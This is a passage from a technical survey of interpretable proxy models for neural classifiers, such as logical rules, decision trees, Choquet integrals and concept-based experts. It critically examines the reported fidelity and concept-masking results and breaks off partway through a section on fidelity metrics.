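Only the last candidate separates image 1 from the other two. Aleph keeps it as a rule, removes image 1 from the examples left to cover, and stops. With more positive examples, it might need several rules, and the proxy would classify an image as "face" if any of them covered it.

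Three images are too few to determine a single rule. A rule that requires something above the nose and something above the mouth would fit them equally well. A fourth image with the nose and mouth swapped would eliminate this alternative, which would wrongly accept the image because the eyes are still above both. The rule Aleph learns therefore depends heavily on which examples it receives.

### The rules for the three networks

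Rabold and colleagues gave Aleph 100 of the 1,998 test images for each network. For each of the two answers, they chose the 50 images with a confidence closest to 0.5, because these should show where the network switches between answers. The chosen images still had confidences ranging from 0 to 1, so few test images can have been near the dividing line.

For VGG16, Aleph found a single rule, shown here with its conditions reordered and its variables renamed:

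```
face(F) :- isa(N, nose), isa(M, mouth),
           top_of(N, M), top_of(P, N),
           contains(F, N), contains(F, M), contains(F, P).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and the commas mean "and". Under this rule, image F is a face if it contains a nose, a mouth below the nose, and some other part P above the nose. The rule does not specify what P is, but it must be an eye because the mouth is below the nose and the eyes are the only other parts.

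The rule has no condition for the second eye, but it doesn't need one on the Picasso data. If the parts only trade places among the four usual positions, there are 12 possible arrangements (4! / 2, because the two eyes are interchangeable), and only the normal face has something above the nose and the mouth below it. On other data, the rule would wrongly accept a face with one eye missing or with its second eye on the chin.

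Rabold and colleagues tested the rules by comparing the rules' classifications with the networks' classifications on the 1,998 test images. All three rules require a nose and a mouth, and the table gives their other conditions.

| Network | Other conditions | Agreement | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | The nose is above the mouth, and some part is above the nose | 99.60% | 8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | The same as for VGG16 | 99.75% | 5 |
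| AlexNet | Some part is above the mouth, above the nose and to the left of the nose | 99.05% | 19 |

These scores appear to include the 100 images that Aleph learned from, but leaving those out would hardly change the scores. Even if all 19 of AlexNet's disagreements were among the other 1,898 images, the agreement would still be 99.0 percent. However, the scores are weak evidence about how the networks work. The networks are more than 99 percent accurate, so any correct description of a normal face would agree with them almost as often.

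AlexNet's rule is odd because it never requires the nose to be above the mouth. If the two are swapped, the left eye is still above both, so whether the rule rejects the image depends on whether the eye counts as being to the left of the nose. With the eye at (30, 30) and the nose at (50, 75), it doesn't, because the vertical distance of 45 is more than twice the horizontal distance of 20, and the rule rejects the image. If the nose were at (50, 65), the vertical distance would be 35, and the rule would accept the scrambled face. This may be one reason AlexNet has the most disagreements.

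The high agreement also shows that rough masks can be good enough for rules about arrangement. The rules use only the midpoint of each mask, and the parts of a face are far enough apart that small errors rarely change which part is higher.

### What rules can express that trees and weights cannot

Suppose we fitted a decision tree to the Picasso data using only whether each image contains an eye, a nose and a mouth. Perfect detectors would find all three in every image, so the tree, or a linear model with the same inputs, could only guess.

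The engineer could add a column for each relation. Four parts form 12 ordered pairs, so two relations require 24 columns. This would work for faces because the parts are few and always the same. But a building with 12 windows has 132 ordered pairs of windows and would need 264 columns. It is also unclear which window in the next photograph should be "window 3". First-order rules, the kind that Aleph learns, avoid this problem because their variables can stand for any object. Rabold and colleagues give the example of a tower, where windows are above each other, and a bungalow, where they are side by side. One rule describes the tower, however many windows it has:

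```
tower(F) :- contains(F, A), isa(A, window),
            contains(F, B), isa(B, window), top_of(A, B).
```

Variables also let a rule specify how many objects an image must contain. A rule for bicycles could require that A and B are both wheels and are different objects. A tree can do this only if someone has prepared a column with the number of wheels.

A tree can check that an image contains no wheel, but rules can express more complicated kinds of absence, such as "no window is above the door". In one of Rabold and colleagues' examples, from quality control, a metal wheel rim passes inspection if it has no blowhole (a small cavity left by casting) that is half a millimetre or larger. Rules can also refer to themselves, so they can describe a row of stones of any length in which each stone is bigger than the one before. However, the rules learned from Picasso contain no counts, absences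 or self-references, so the experiment shows only that relations can be learned.

These rules are limited by the relations someone chooses before learning starts. If a network relied on the distance between the eyes, for example, no combination of top_of and left_of could reproduce that. Rabold and colleagues' program also assumes exactly one nose, one mouth and two eyes, and its detectors need each part to have a similar size in every image. A street scene with several pedestrians at different distances violates both assumptions. Rabold and colleagues suggest training separate detectors for near and distant objects and merging the results.

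The search also takes a lot of computation. Every additional condition in the most specific rule doubles the number of possible subsets. The 13 conditions in the toy example give 8,192 subsets, and 30 conditions would give more than a billion. Aleph doesn't have to try them all, but in practice it can handle only a limited number of concepts and relations.

Errors in the facts also make learning harder, because the strict form of ILP requires the rules to cover every positive example and no negative ones. If the nose detector fails on one face, the learner has to find another rule for that image or store the image as an exception.

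Rabold and colleagues did not measure the completeness of their concepts, meaning how much of what the network needs is contained in eyes, noses and mouths. It was fairly safe to assume that these parts are what matter on the Picasso data set, because it consists of rearrangements of them. For most real tasks, nobody knows the right list of concepts in advance, so they propose either using concepts that an algorithm finds in the network or starting with a much larger list, because ILP is good at ignoring irrelevant facts.

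### CoReX: concepts without labels

Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) used the second approach in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*. Their method, CoReX (concept- and relation-based explainer), needs no labelled parts. It treats each filter in the network's last convolutional layer as a concept and calculates how much each filter contributed to the network's output for a given image.

The calculation starts from the class score and works backwards through the layers. Each unit j passes its relevance R_j on to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

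R_i = Σ_j [ a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj ] R_j

Here a_i is the activation of unit i and w_ij is the weight of its connection to unit j. Suppose unit j has a relevance of 9 and receives 4 from one unit and 2 from another. The two units get relevances of 6 and 3. If the second unit had contributed −1 instead of 2, they would get 12 and −3. The relevances sum to 9 in both cases, and the negative value means the second unit counted against the class.

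Concept relevance propagation finds where a concept matters in the image by setting the relevance of all other filters in the layer to zero and continuing the calculation down to the pixels. CoReX then draws a polygon around each relevant region and uses these polygons in place of Rabold and colleagues' masks.

CoReX records only filters whose relevance is above a threshold, and whether each one counted for or against the class. It also uses a much longer list of relations. Besides above, below, left and right, the list includes eight compass directions, closeness, overlap, containment, and lying between two other concepts. Aleph then learns the rules as before, with the network's predictions as the target.

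The resulting rules refer to filters by number. One of the rules for Picasso is "Face, if concept 357 is above concept 407". To understand it, a person has to look at the image regions where filters 357 and 407 were most relevant and name each one. For a network that separates teapots from vases, naming the filters this way gives a rule such as "teapot, if the spout is to the right of the handle". *LLEXICORP* (2025) uses a language model to name each concept from an image and a map of the region relevant to that concept. This saves labour, but the names can be wrong even when they sound plausible.

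The approach also assumes that each filter represents one concept, but in Fong and Vedaldi's experiments with AlexNet, many filters responded to several concepts. A CoReX rule can therefore be correct about filter 407 even though no single word describes that filter.

### How closely CoReX matched its networks

Finzel and colleagues tested CoReX on four data sets, each with two classes:

- Picasso, with normal and scrambled faces.
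- Adience, a collection of everyday photographs of faces labelled female or male.
- Teapots and vases from ImageNet.
- PathMNIST, a set of small microscope images of colon tissue, which they divided into cancerous tissue and all other types.

VGG16 classified the images in the first three datasets, and ResNet-50 classified the tissue images. Finzel and colleagues learned ten sets of rules. They learned separate sets for the network's training and test images, except for teapots and vases, where they used one pool of images. For Adience and for teapots and vases, they also learned rules for each of the two classes. Fidelity ranged from 0.986 to 1.0.

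These fidelity values seem to come from the same images that Aleph learned the rules from. The words "training" and "test" refer to the network's data, and Finzel and colleagues describe no separate images for testing the rules. The values are also consistent with the number of images used to learn the rules. For the teapot rules, they used 331 images and report a fidelity of 0.9970, which is 330 out of 331 after rounding. For Adience, they used 400 images and report 0.9975, which is 399 out of 400.

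This makes the scores less informative than those of Rabold and colleagues, who tested their rules mostly on images that Aleph had not seen. If Aleph finds no general rule for an example, it adds the example itself to its results. Such entries, and rules that fit only one or two images, raise the fidelity on the learning images but do not help predict the network's output for a new image.

The Picasso results suggest that this is a real concern. Rabold and colleagues described VGG16's behaviour on almost all the images with one rule. With CoReX, the three rules with the widest coverage applied to only 44, 43 and 40 of the 257 training images that the network classified as faces, so Aleph produced many narrow rules to cover the rest. The two studies' networks differed, because Finzel and colleagues retrained only the final layers. Even so, labelled eyes, noses and mouths gave a much shorter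 description than numbered filters did.

Finzel and colleagues also tried another ILP system, Popper, which they stopped after at most 30 minutes per run. Its fidelity was only 0.85 to 0.89 on Picasso, the task that depends entirely on arrangement, but 0.99 or higher in all but one run on the other data sets. The choice of rule learner therefore mattered most on Picasso.

### Switching off the concepts in the rules

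Finzel and colleagues tested whether the network depends on the concepts in the rules, since high fidelity doesn't show this. They first masked only the filters that never reached the relevance threshold, by setting their outputs to zero. They then also masked the filters that appear in the rules. If the network depends on those filters, its performance should fall at the second step.

The performance measure was the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the network's positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of positive images that the network finds). A perfect classifier scores 1.

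| Class and source of images | Fidelity | Filters in the rules | F1, irrelevant filters masked | F1, rule filters also masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso face, training | 0.986 | 44 | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Picasso face, test | 0.998 | 31 | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Adience female, training | 1.000 | 10 | 0.991 | 0.944 |
| Adience female, test | 0.998 | 10 | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Adience male, training | 1.000 | 9 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
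| Adience male, test | 0.998 | 6 | 0.871 | 0.867 |
| Teapot | 0.997 | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Vase | 0.997 | 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cancerous tissue, training | 1.000 | 6 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Cancerous tissue, test | 0.998 | 7 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

After masking, the network's F1 score on Picasso fell sharply, to no higher than 0.67 on the test images and far lower on the training images. A classifier that answered "face" for every image in an evenly split set would score 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. The score fell by about 0.05 to 0.06 for the Adience rules about women, and by less than 0.004 or not at all in the other six cases.

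Finzel and colleagues conclude that the results strongly support their hypothesis, though not perfectly. That seems too generous, since the drop was clear in only four of the ten cases. The teapot rules agreed with the network on all but one image, yet the network classified the images perfectly without any of the ten filters in those rules. One explanation is that other filters among the 512 in this VGG16 layer carry the same information about spouts and handles. In that case, the rules could describe something the network uses, even though the particular filters in them are not essential.

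The collapse on Picasso is also hard to interpret. The rules for the training images contain 44 filters, many more than in most of the other cases, and all of them had passed the relevance threshold. Masking any 44 relevant filters might do serious damage. A fairer test would compare the result with the effect of masking 44 equally relevant filters that are not in the rules, but Finzel and colleagues don't report this comparison.

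### Natural images and more classes

CoReX extended logical proxies from generated faces to ordinary photographs, including pictures of birds in a study with four bird experts. But every task had only two classes. PathMNIST has nine types of tissue, and Finzel and colleagues merged eight of them into one class. An engineer could handle more classes by learning a separate set of rules for each one, with images from all other classes as negative examples. But an image might then satisfy the rules for two classes, or for none, and the proxy would need another way to choose an answer.

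*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) uses a related form of rule learning to describe what makes hidden units respond in classifiers of agricultural images. It divides examples into positive and negative ones and adds a knowledge base of facts about them. A program called DL-Learner then searches for a logical expression that fits the positive examples and excludes the negative ones. Such expressions could help explain CoReX's numbered filters, but they don't by themselves reproduce the classifier's decisions.

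*Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) introduces γILP, which learns first-order rules from images without labels for the objects in them. It clusters similar objects and uses the clusters as symbols. Its learning process is differentiable, so it can improve the rules through many small numerical adjustments, as in neural network training, instead of searching through subsets of conditions as Aleph does. The method performed well on several relational data sets and on Kandinsky patterns, which are generated pictures of simple coloured shapes. However, γILP learns to classify the images itself and is not a proxy for an existing network. The paper also leaves rules about spatial arrangement, which Picasso requires, to future work.

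## What other kinds of model can serve as the proxy?

Logical rules with variables suit decisions that depend on how parts are arranged. Many proxies need only a list of concept values for each image, without positions or relations. These include decision trees, linear models, scoring formulas and small networks that can be converted into logic. They differ in which combinations of concepts they can express and in how large they become. Some take their concepts from a source other than the original network's activations, which limits what they can reveal about that network.

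### Trees and linear models

In a linear proxy, a concept changes the score in the same direction whatever else the image contains. A decision tree tests one concept at a time, and the result of each test determines which concept it tests next.

Suppose a network flags photographs of cars whose headlights don't suit the conditions. Two detectors indicate whether the scene is dark (d) and whether the headlights are on (l).

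| Dark, d | Lights on, l | Network's answer | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | not flagged | 60% |
| 1 | 1 | not flagged | 30% |
| 0 | 1 | flagged | 8% |
| 1 | 0 | flagged | 2% |

A linear proxy flags a car if w₁d + w₂l + b is above zero. To match all four rows, it would have to meet four conditions:

b ≤ 0

w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

w₂ + b > 0

w₁ + b > 0

Adding the first two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, while adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. No weights can satisfy both, so a linear proxy can match at most three rows. Its fidelity is highest when the row it gets wrong is the rarest one. With w₁ = −1, w₂ = 1 and b = −0.5, the proxy flags only cars with their lights on in daylight. Its fidelity is 98 percent, but it misses every unlit car in the dark, the case a safety engineer would care about most.

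A tree of depth two matches all four rows by testing for darkness, then testing the lights in each branch. The linear model can also match them if an engineer adds a column for the product dl, since d + l − 2dl is 1 for flagged cars and 0 for the rest. But 112 concepts form 6,216 pairs, and the engineer may not know in advance which pairs matter.

Tree learners can miss interactions too, because they usually choose each split by how well it separates the classes on its own. If the four rows were equally common, half of the images in each branch would still be flagged after a split on darkness, so the split would look useless. A learner that stops when no single split helps would never reach the second level.

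### Concept-based model extraction

*Now You See Me (CME)* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2020) used trees and logistic regression, a linear model that converts its scores into class probabilities, as proxies. Its method, concept-based model extraction (CME), needs concept labels for only a small part of the network's training images. CME runs labelled and unlabelled images through the network and trains concept detectors on each layer's activations. For simple images, the detectors used label spreading, which passes labels to unlabelled images with similar activations. For each concept, CME then picks the layer whose detector has the lowest error.

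A concept in CME can have several values, such as "square" or "circle" for the concept "shape". Separate yes-or-no detectors for squares and circles could both give a positive result for the same object. CME then fits the tree or the regression to the outputs of its concept detectors.

The first two tests used generated black-and-white shapes and 100 images with concept labels. One network classified images by shape, and the other by shape and size together. The proxies agreed with the first network on 100 percent of test images and with the second on 99.3 percent. These results confirm that the method works, but the tasks were easy for a concept-based proxy because the classes were concepts or pairs of concepts.

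A third network identified 200 bird species in photographs with 82.7 percent accuracy. Kazhdan and colleagues used 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, and 15 labelled images per species. The proxy agreed with the network on only 74.4 percent of test images. They concluded that the network was not "concept-decomposable", meaning it relied partly on information outside the listed concepts. Their evidence was that even a concept bottleneck model trained with full concept labels agreed with the network on only 77.5 percent.

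That comparison is inconclusive. The bottleneck model learned to predict the true species, not the network's answers, so 77.5 percent isn't an upper limit on a proxy's fidelity. Detector errors may also have lowered the score, since the detectors got at least four concepts wrong on a quarter of the test images. With the correct concept values, logistic regression identified the species 96.4 percent of the time, so the concepts contained enough information to tell the birds apart. Low fidelity alone doesn't show whether the network uses other information or the detectors get the concepts wrong.

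### Learning the concepts and the proxy together

CME builds its concept detectors before it fits the tree, so the tree can only use the concepts people supplied. *SurroCBM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) learns the concepts and the trees at the same time, without concept labels. An encoder network turns each image into a few numbers, which serve as the concept values. A decoder rebuilds the image from these numbers, and a tree uses them to predict the original network's answer. Because the concepts come from the images rather than the original network's activations, the method needs only that network's outputs.

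Training minimises a sum of three losses:

L = L_I + λ₁L_F + λ₂L_E

L_I, the identifiability loss, is small when the decoder can rebuild the image and the concept values follow a simple standard distribution. L_F, the fidelity loss, measures the distance between the proxy's outputs and the network's. L_E, the explainability loss, penalises statistically dependent concepts, trees that use many concepts, and complicated trees. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weights of the losses. Several networks can share one set of concepts, and a mask of zeros and ones selects the concepts each network's tree may use.

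The decoder also supplies extra training data. The procedure for raising fidelity has four steps:

1. Choose values for the concepts that the mask marks as relevant to the network.
2. For each choice, draw several sets of random values for the remaining concepts.
3. Decode each complete set of values into an image and obtain the network's answer for it.
4. Continue training on these images with the same loss.

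Trepan also generated examples for the network to label, but it drew each input feature separately, whereas SurroCBM draws concept values, which a decoder turns into pixels.

Pan and colleagues tested this on images of three handwritten digits, each 0, 1 or 5. They call the percentages below "accuracy" but present them as evidence of fidelity.

| Network's task | Concepts used | Nodes in the tree | Before extra data | After extra data |
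|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the first digit | 1 | 2 | 93.6% | 96.0% |
| Odd or even number | 1 | 2 | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| Are the last two digits equal? | 2 | 8 | 88.2% | 94.5% |
| Sum of the digits | 3 | 27 | 51.6% | 73.2% |

The extra data helped most where the proxy was weakest, but the largest tree still failed on more than a quarter of the images in the sum task, which has ten possible answers. These trees are also harder to read than one would expect from their node counts, because they are soft decision trees, in which every node tests a weighted sum of concepts. The tree for equal digits needed two separate regions for the single case "both are 5", which Pan and colleagues attribute to inconsistent starting points in training.

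People name the concepts afterwards by changing one value at a time and looking at the decoded images. Changing one value turned the last digit from 0 into 5 and then into 1, which showed that it represented that digit. Six values were enough to describe these images, but Pan and colleagues tested only handwritten digits, and street scenes vary far more.

### A student built from pairs of concepts

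Distillation means training one model on the output scores of another. In *Cutting the Black Box*, Atienza, Bresson and colleagues (2024) used their method, CB2, to distill image classifiers into a kind of model from multi-criteria decision analysis, a field that develops transparent formulas for weighing several criteria.

The inputs come from CLIP, a separate model trained on images and their captions. CLIP converts both images and text into lists of numbers that are similar when the text fits the image. CB2 scores each image against a dictionary of phrases, such as "truck cab" and "tail feathers", that excludes the class names. This avoids collecting labelled examples. However, the student can use information that the classifier never extracted, because the concepts don't come from the classifier's activations.

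For each class, the student combines the concept scores u₁ to u_k in a formula called a 2-additive Choquet integral:

CI(u) = Σ aᵢuᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼ min(uᵢ, uⱼ) + Σ cᵢⱼ max(uᵢ, uⱼ)

The last two sums run over all pairs of concepts. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. A min term is large only if both concepts score high, while a max term is large if either does. For example, a truck score might put a weight of 0.2 on "cab", 0.5 on the minimum of "cab" and "trailer", and 0.3 on their maximum. If cab scores 0.8 and trailer scores 0.2, the truck score is 0.16 + 0.10 + 0.24 = 0.50. Raising trailer to 0.8 increases the truck score to 0.80.

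Because the weights can't be negative, a class score never falls when one concept gets stronger and the others stay the same. The formula therefore can't directly express "wheels but no wings".

The weights also show how much each concept matters. A concept's share, its Shapley value, is its own weight plus half the weight of every pair it belongs to. In the truck example, cab's share is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and trailer's is 0.4. The full student has two levels of these formulas, so CB2 multiplies the shares along the path from the concept to the class score.

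Training combines the distillation loss with an alignment loss, which is lower when a small network can convert the student's intermediate values into the teacher's penultimate-layer activations and back. Atienza and colleagues intend this to make the student reach its answers for the same reasons as the teacher.

They conclude that decisions depend mainly on a few concepts. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, four concepts carried about 75 percent of the weight for trucks: delivery branding, truck cab, trailer and heavy-duty tyres. For deer, most of the weight was on "grazing", so the network might misclassify a deer on a beach. But for cats, about 60 percent of the weight was spread over concepts outside the top few.

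These are weights in the student, so they describe the teacher only to the extent that the two agree. Atienza and colleagues set out to measure that agreement, but their results tables give accuracy on the true labels. Those accuracies still put an upper limit on fidelity. If a teacher is right on 88 percent of images and its student on 47 percent, the teacher is right and the student wrong on at least 41 percent, so fidelity can't exceed 59 percent.

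| Teacher | Data | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Highest possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 89% | 91% | 98% |
| VGG | CIFAR-10 | 85% | 70% | 85% |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| Vision transformer | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 88% | 47% | 59% |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 78% | 27% | 49% |
| Vision transformer | Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 80% | 21% | 41% |

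The ResNet student was more accurate than its teacher, which is a bad sign by Zhou's standard. Its fidelity could be anywhere from 80 to 98 percent. Its accuracy also depended on the dictionary, falling from 91 to 37 percent when Atienza and colleagues replaced the class-related phrases with a dictionary that included common English words.

A student that disagrees with its teacher on at least two images in five is poor evidence about the teacher. Atienza and colleagues remark that low accuracy doesn't seem to make the explanations less relevant, but the explanations may well look sensible whatever the teacher does, because CLIP associates clothes with sleeves and collars. The finding about few concepts is most credible for CIFAR-10.

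CLIP can also be the model under study. *Advancing Interpretability of CLIP Representations with Concept Surrogate Model* (2025) presents EXPLAIN-R, a linear proxy for CLIP's image representations. CLIP has no fixed classes for the proxy to reproduce, so EXPLAIN-R learns to match the similarity CLIP assigns to any two images. It describes each image as a weighted sum of concepts visible in it.

### Several readable models and a remainder

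All of these proxies use one readable model for every input. In *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) argue that different images may need different explanations and that some may have no simple explanation. Their method, "route, interpret, repeat", splits the network into several readable experts and a residual network that handles whatever is left.

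In each round, a selector uses an image's concept values to determine whether the current expert should handle it, and the expert learns to match the network on the images it receives. The method then subtracts the expert's output from the network's and retrains the network's last few layers to approximate the difference. This retrained network, the residual, is the starting network for the next round. In the experiments, the rounds continued until the experts covered at least 90 percent of the images or the residual's accuracy fell below 70 percent.

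Coverage is the share of images that the selectors send to an expert. For a single selector π and m images with concept values c₁ to c_m:

coverage = (1/m) Σ π(c_j)

If three experts handle 400, 300 and 200 images out of 1,000, their combined coverage is 90 percent. If they match the network's predictions on 95 percent of those images, the readable part of the proxy reproduces 855 of the 1,000 predictions. Reporting the 95 percent fidelity without the coverage would be misleading.

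Each expert is a logic explained network, a small neural network that puts an attention weight on every concept and learns to ignore most of them. To explain an image, the method adds concepts from the highest weight down until the expert gives the same answer as it does with all of them. It then combines the selected concepts into a formula with "and", "or" and "not". For the bay-breasted warbler, one expert's formulas included a solid belly pattern, while another's included grey legs. Ghosh and colleagues call this first-order logic, but the formulas have no variables for individual parts, so unlike Rabold and colleagues' rules, they can't express how parts are arranged.

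Ghosh and colleagues report accuracy on the true labels, not fidelity. The table shows this accuracy as a percentage for the bird photographs and for AwA2, a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal. For comparison, it includes a single model of the same readable type, with and without a residual network that corrects its errors.

| Data and network | Network | Experts (coverage) | Experts and final residual | One readable model | One readable model with a residual |
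|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-101 | 88 | 86 (90) | 84 | 80 | 85 |
| Birds, vision transformer | 92 | 91 (95) | 90 | 89 | 91 |
| AwA2, ResNet-101 | 89 | 87 (91) | 86 | 85 | 88 |
| AwA2, vision transformer | 99 | 97 (94) | 94 | 96 | 98 |

It would be fairer to compare the experts with the original network on only the images the experts handle, because the hardest images can be left to the residual. The experts appear to come within two points of the network's accuracy on all the images. In the first row, they are 86 percent accurate on 90 percent of the images and overall accuracy is 84 percent, which would put the residual's accuracy at about 66 percent. The original network also did badly on the residual's images.

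Two design choices limit how readable the mixture is. The selectors are neural networks, so inspecting them doesn't show which expert will handle a given image. The formulas summarise individual images that the experts have processed, so a new image might produce a new formula. The training loss also gives the true labels a small weight, between 1 and 10 percent in the published settings, which makes the experts slightly less likely to reproduce the network's mistakes.

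The experts drew on a richer set of concepts than the single readable model. For the vision transformer on birds, their ten most important concepts had a completeness of 0.9, compared with 0.75 for the single model. The formulas could also expose a shortcut. Ghosh and colleagues trained a network to separate waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually indicated the answer. The network recognised 96 percent of waterbirds on water but only 67 percent on land. For one waterbird that it misclassified as a landbird, the formula contained the concept "forest".

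The method needs concept labels, which for one set of chest X-rays came from a program that extracts findings from radiology reports. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows that the detector's weights are still optimal if the errors in such labels are, on average, unrelated to the network's activations. A program that overlooks a finding at random could meet this condition, but one that overlooks it mainly in a certain type of image could not if the activations also reflect that type.

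### Logical formulas for graph networks and transformers

A graph neural network takes in a set of nodes and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The natural concepts here are motifs, which are small patterns of linked nodes. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) introduced GLGExplainer, a proxy built from such motifs.

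The method starts with a local explainer, which marks the most important links in each graph and so extracts one or more fragments. A second graph network converts each fragment into ten numbers. The method then learns a few prototypes, typical points in this space, and assigns each fragment to the nearest one. Each prototype acts as a concept, which is present in a graph if any of the graph's fragments is assigned to that prototype. A logic explained network learns to reproduce the original network's predictions from these concepts and yields a formula for each class. Training updates the prototypes, the fragment network and the logic network together, with extra loss terms that keep prototypes and fragments close.

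Azzolin and colleagues tested it on three tasks, running the method five times on each.

| Task | Prototypes | Fidelity on test graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Random graphs with added shapes (house, grid, wheel) | 6 | 0.96 |
| Molecules that do or don't cause mutations | 2 | 0.81 |
| Hospital contacts: is the person at the centre a doctor or a nurse? | 4 | 0.85 |

In the first task, a graph belongs to class 1 if it contains exactly two of the three shapes. No linear proxy over the three shapes could express this rule, because the score must rise from one shape to two and fall from two to three. The formula was almost right but put graphs with all three shapes in class 1. The original network made the same mistake on every such graph in its training data, so the formula had reproduced the network's behaviour, as a proxy should.

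The molecule formula was much cruder. It reduced to whether the molecule had a nitro group (NO₂), a known sign of mutagenicity. Chemists also associate three or more fused rings with mutations, but the formula included no concept for rings. It was easy to read but mispredicted the network's answer for about one molecule in five.

The number of prototypes affected concept purity, which measures how consistently a prototype's fragments show the same motif, far more than fidelity. On the graphs with shapes, going from two prototypes to six doubled purity from 0.42 to 0.84 but raised validation fidelity only from 0.93 to 0.95. A proxy can therefore match its network well even when its concepts mix several motifs. Any errors the local explainer makes when it cuts out the fragments also carry over into the formulas.

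*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) gets formulas for graph networks from an ordinary decision tree. It describes each node by a list of true-or-false properties, fits one shallow tree to the network's predictions, and joins all leaves for the same class with "or". Converted this way, the headlight tree becomes "flag the car if it is dark and the lights are off, or if it is not dark and the lights are on".

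Recent work has also extended formulas to transformers, the type of network behind most current language models and many image models. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) selects the units in a layer that are most informative about each class and finds an activation threshold for each unit. A unit counts as "true" when its activation is above its threshold, and the method builds logical rules from these true-or-false values. As with the numbered filters in CoReX, someone then has to work out what each unit stands for.

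Vision transformers spread information over many units, which makes concepts hard to isolate, according to the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). The survey describes NeSyViT, which adds a layer to the part of the transformer that summarises the whole image. Training pushes each unit in this layer towards 0 or 1 and allows only a few to be active at once. A rule learner called FOLD-SE-M then turns the units into a list of rules applied in order, and an automatic step names the units.

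### Expressiveness and size

The headlight example favoured trees, but a linear model is far shorter for some decisions. One example is a network that answers "yes" when at least five of ten concepts are present. A linear proxy needs ten weights of 1 and a bias of −4.5. A formula made of "and" and "or" needs 252 clauses, one for every set of five concepts. A tree that tests one concept at a time needs at least 252 leaves for "yes" alone. Craven and Shavlik's splits of the form "at least m of n" avoid this growth by counting the concepts in a single node.

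A Choquet formula with k concepts has k² weights, so 100 concepts would need 10,000 weights per class. CB2 reduces this number by using two levels. With ten groups of ten concepts, each group has 100 weights and the top level has another 100, for a total of 1,100. However, two concepts can form a pair directly only if they are in the same group, and CB2 assigns concepts to groups at random.

Finding the smallest proxy can be hard even when an exact one exists. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) discusses a 2020 algorithm by Vidal and Schiffer that converts a collection of decision trees into the smallest single tree with identical outputs. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly as the collection grows. People who build proxies for deep networks don't aim for exact equivalence, so they choose a size limit and accept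 the remaining disagreements with the network.

| Family | What it can express | How its size grows |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | A fixed contribution from each concept, and counts such as "at least five of ten" | One weight per concept for each class |
| Decision tree (CME) | Any combination of concept values, including absence | Up to twice as many leaves with each extra level |
| Soft decision tree (SurroCBM) | Combinations of weighted sums of concepts | Up to twice as many nodes with each extra level, and one weight per concept in every node |
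| Choquet formula (CB2) | "Both of these" and "either of these" for pairs, but no concept that lowers a score | The square of the number of concepts in a group |
| Mixture of experts (Ghosh and colleagues) | Different formulas for different images, with some images left unexplained | The sum of all the experts' formulas, plus selectors and a residual that nobody can read |
| Logical formula over concepts (GLGExplainer) | Any combination of "and", "or" and "not" | Up to twice as many clauses with each extra concept |
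| First-order rules (Rabold and colleagues, CoReX) | Relations between parts, counts of parts, and absence | With the number of rules and conditions, but not with the number of objects in the image |

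## How closely does a proxy match its network, and how is this measured?

Most studies of proxies report only the share of test inputs that the proxy and the network put in the same class. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 34 works that compare a proxy's outputs with the original model's. The share of matching classifications is easy to compute, but if the network is very accurate, almost any sensible description of the task will agree with it on most inputs.

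### Agreement on labels

Label agreement is the share of inputs in one test set to which the network f and the proxy p give the same label. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) distinguishes it from probabilistic fidelity, the probability that f and p agree on an input drawn at random from a stated distribution. An inspector usually wants to know this probability, but label agreement estimates it only for inputs that resemble the test set.

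Label agreement is misleading when one class is rare. If a network detects a pedestrian in 2 of every 100 images, a proxy that always outputs "no pedestrian" has a fidelity of 98 percent. According to *Unifying VXAI*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) handled unbalanced data by calculating fidelity separately for each class. In this example, the proxy's fidelity would be 100 percent on images where the network detects no pedestrian and 0 percent on images where it detects one.

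Another remedy is to subtract the agreement that would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa does this with the formula

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

where A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected from two models that assign classes at random, each with its usual frequencies. If sₖ and tₖ are the shares of inputs that the network and the proxy put in class k, then E = Σ sₖtₖ. For the proxy that never reports a pedestrian, E = 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98, so κ = 0.

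Kappa can still be high when a proxy fails on a whole group of inputs. The linear headlight proxy, which agreed with its network on 98 percent of images, flagged cars in 8 percent of them, while the network flagged cars in 10 percent. This gives a chance agreement of E = 0.836 and κ = 0.88, even though the proxy misses every unlit car in the dark. The failure would show up only if agreement were measured separately on those images.

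### Agreement on the full output

A classifier usually gives a probability for every class, and the label is just the class with the highest one. Two proxies can therefore match all of a network's labels and still differ greatly in the rest of their output. In this example, all three models label the image "pedestrian":

| Model | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Road sign | Distance from the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
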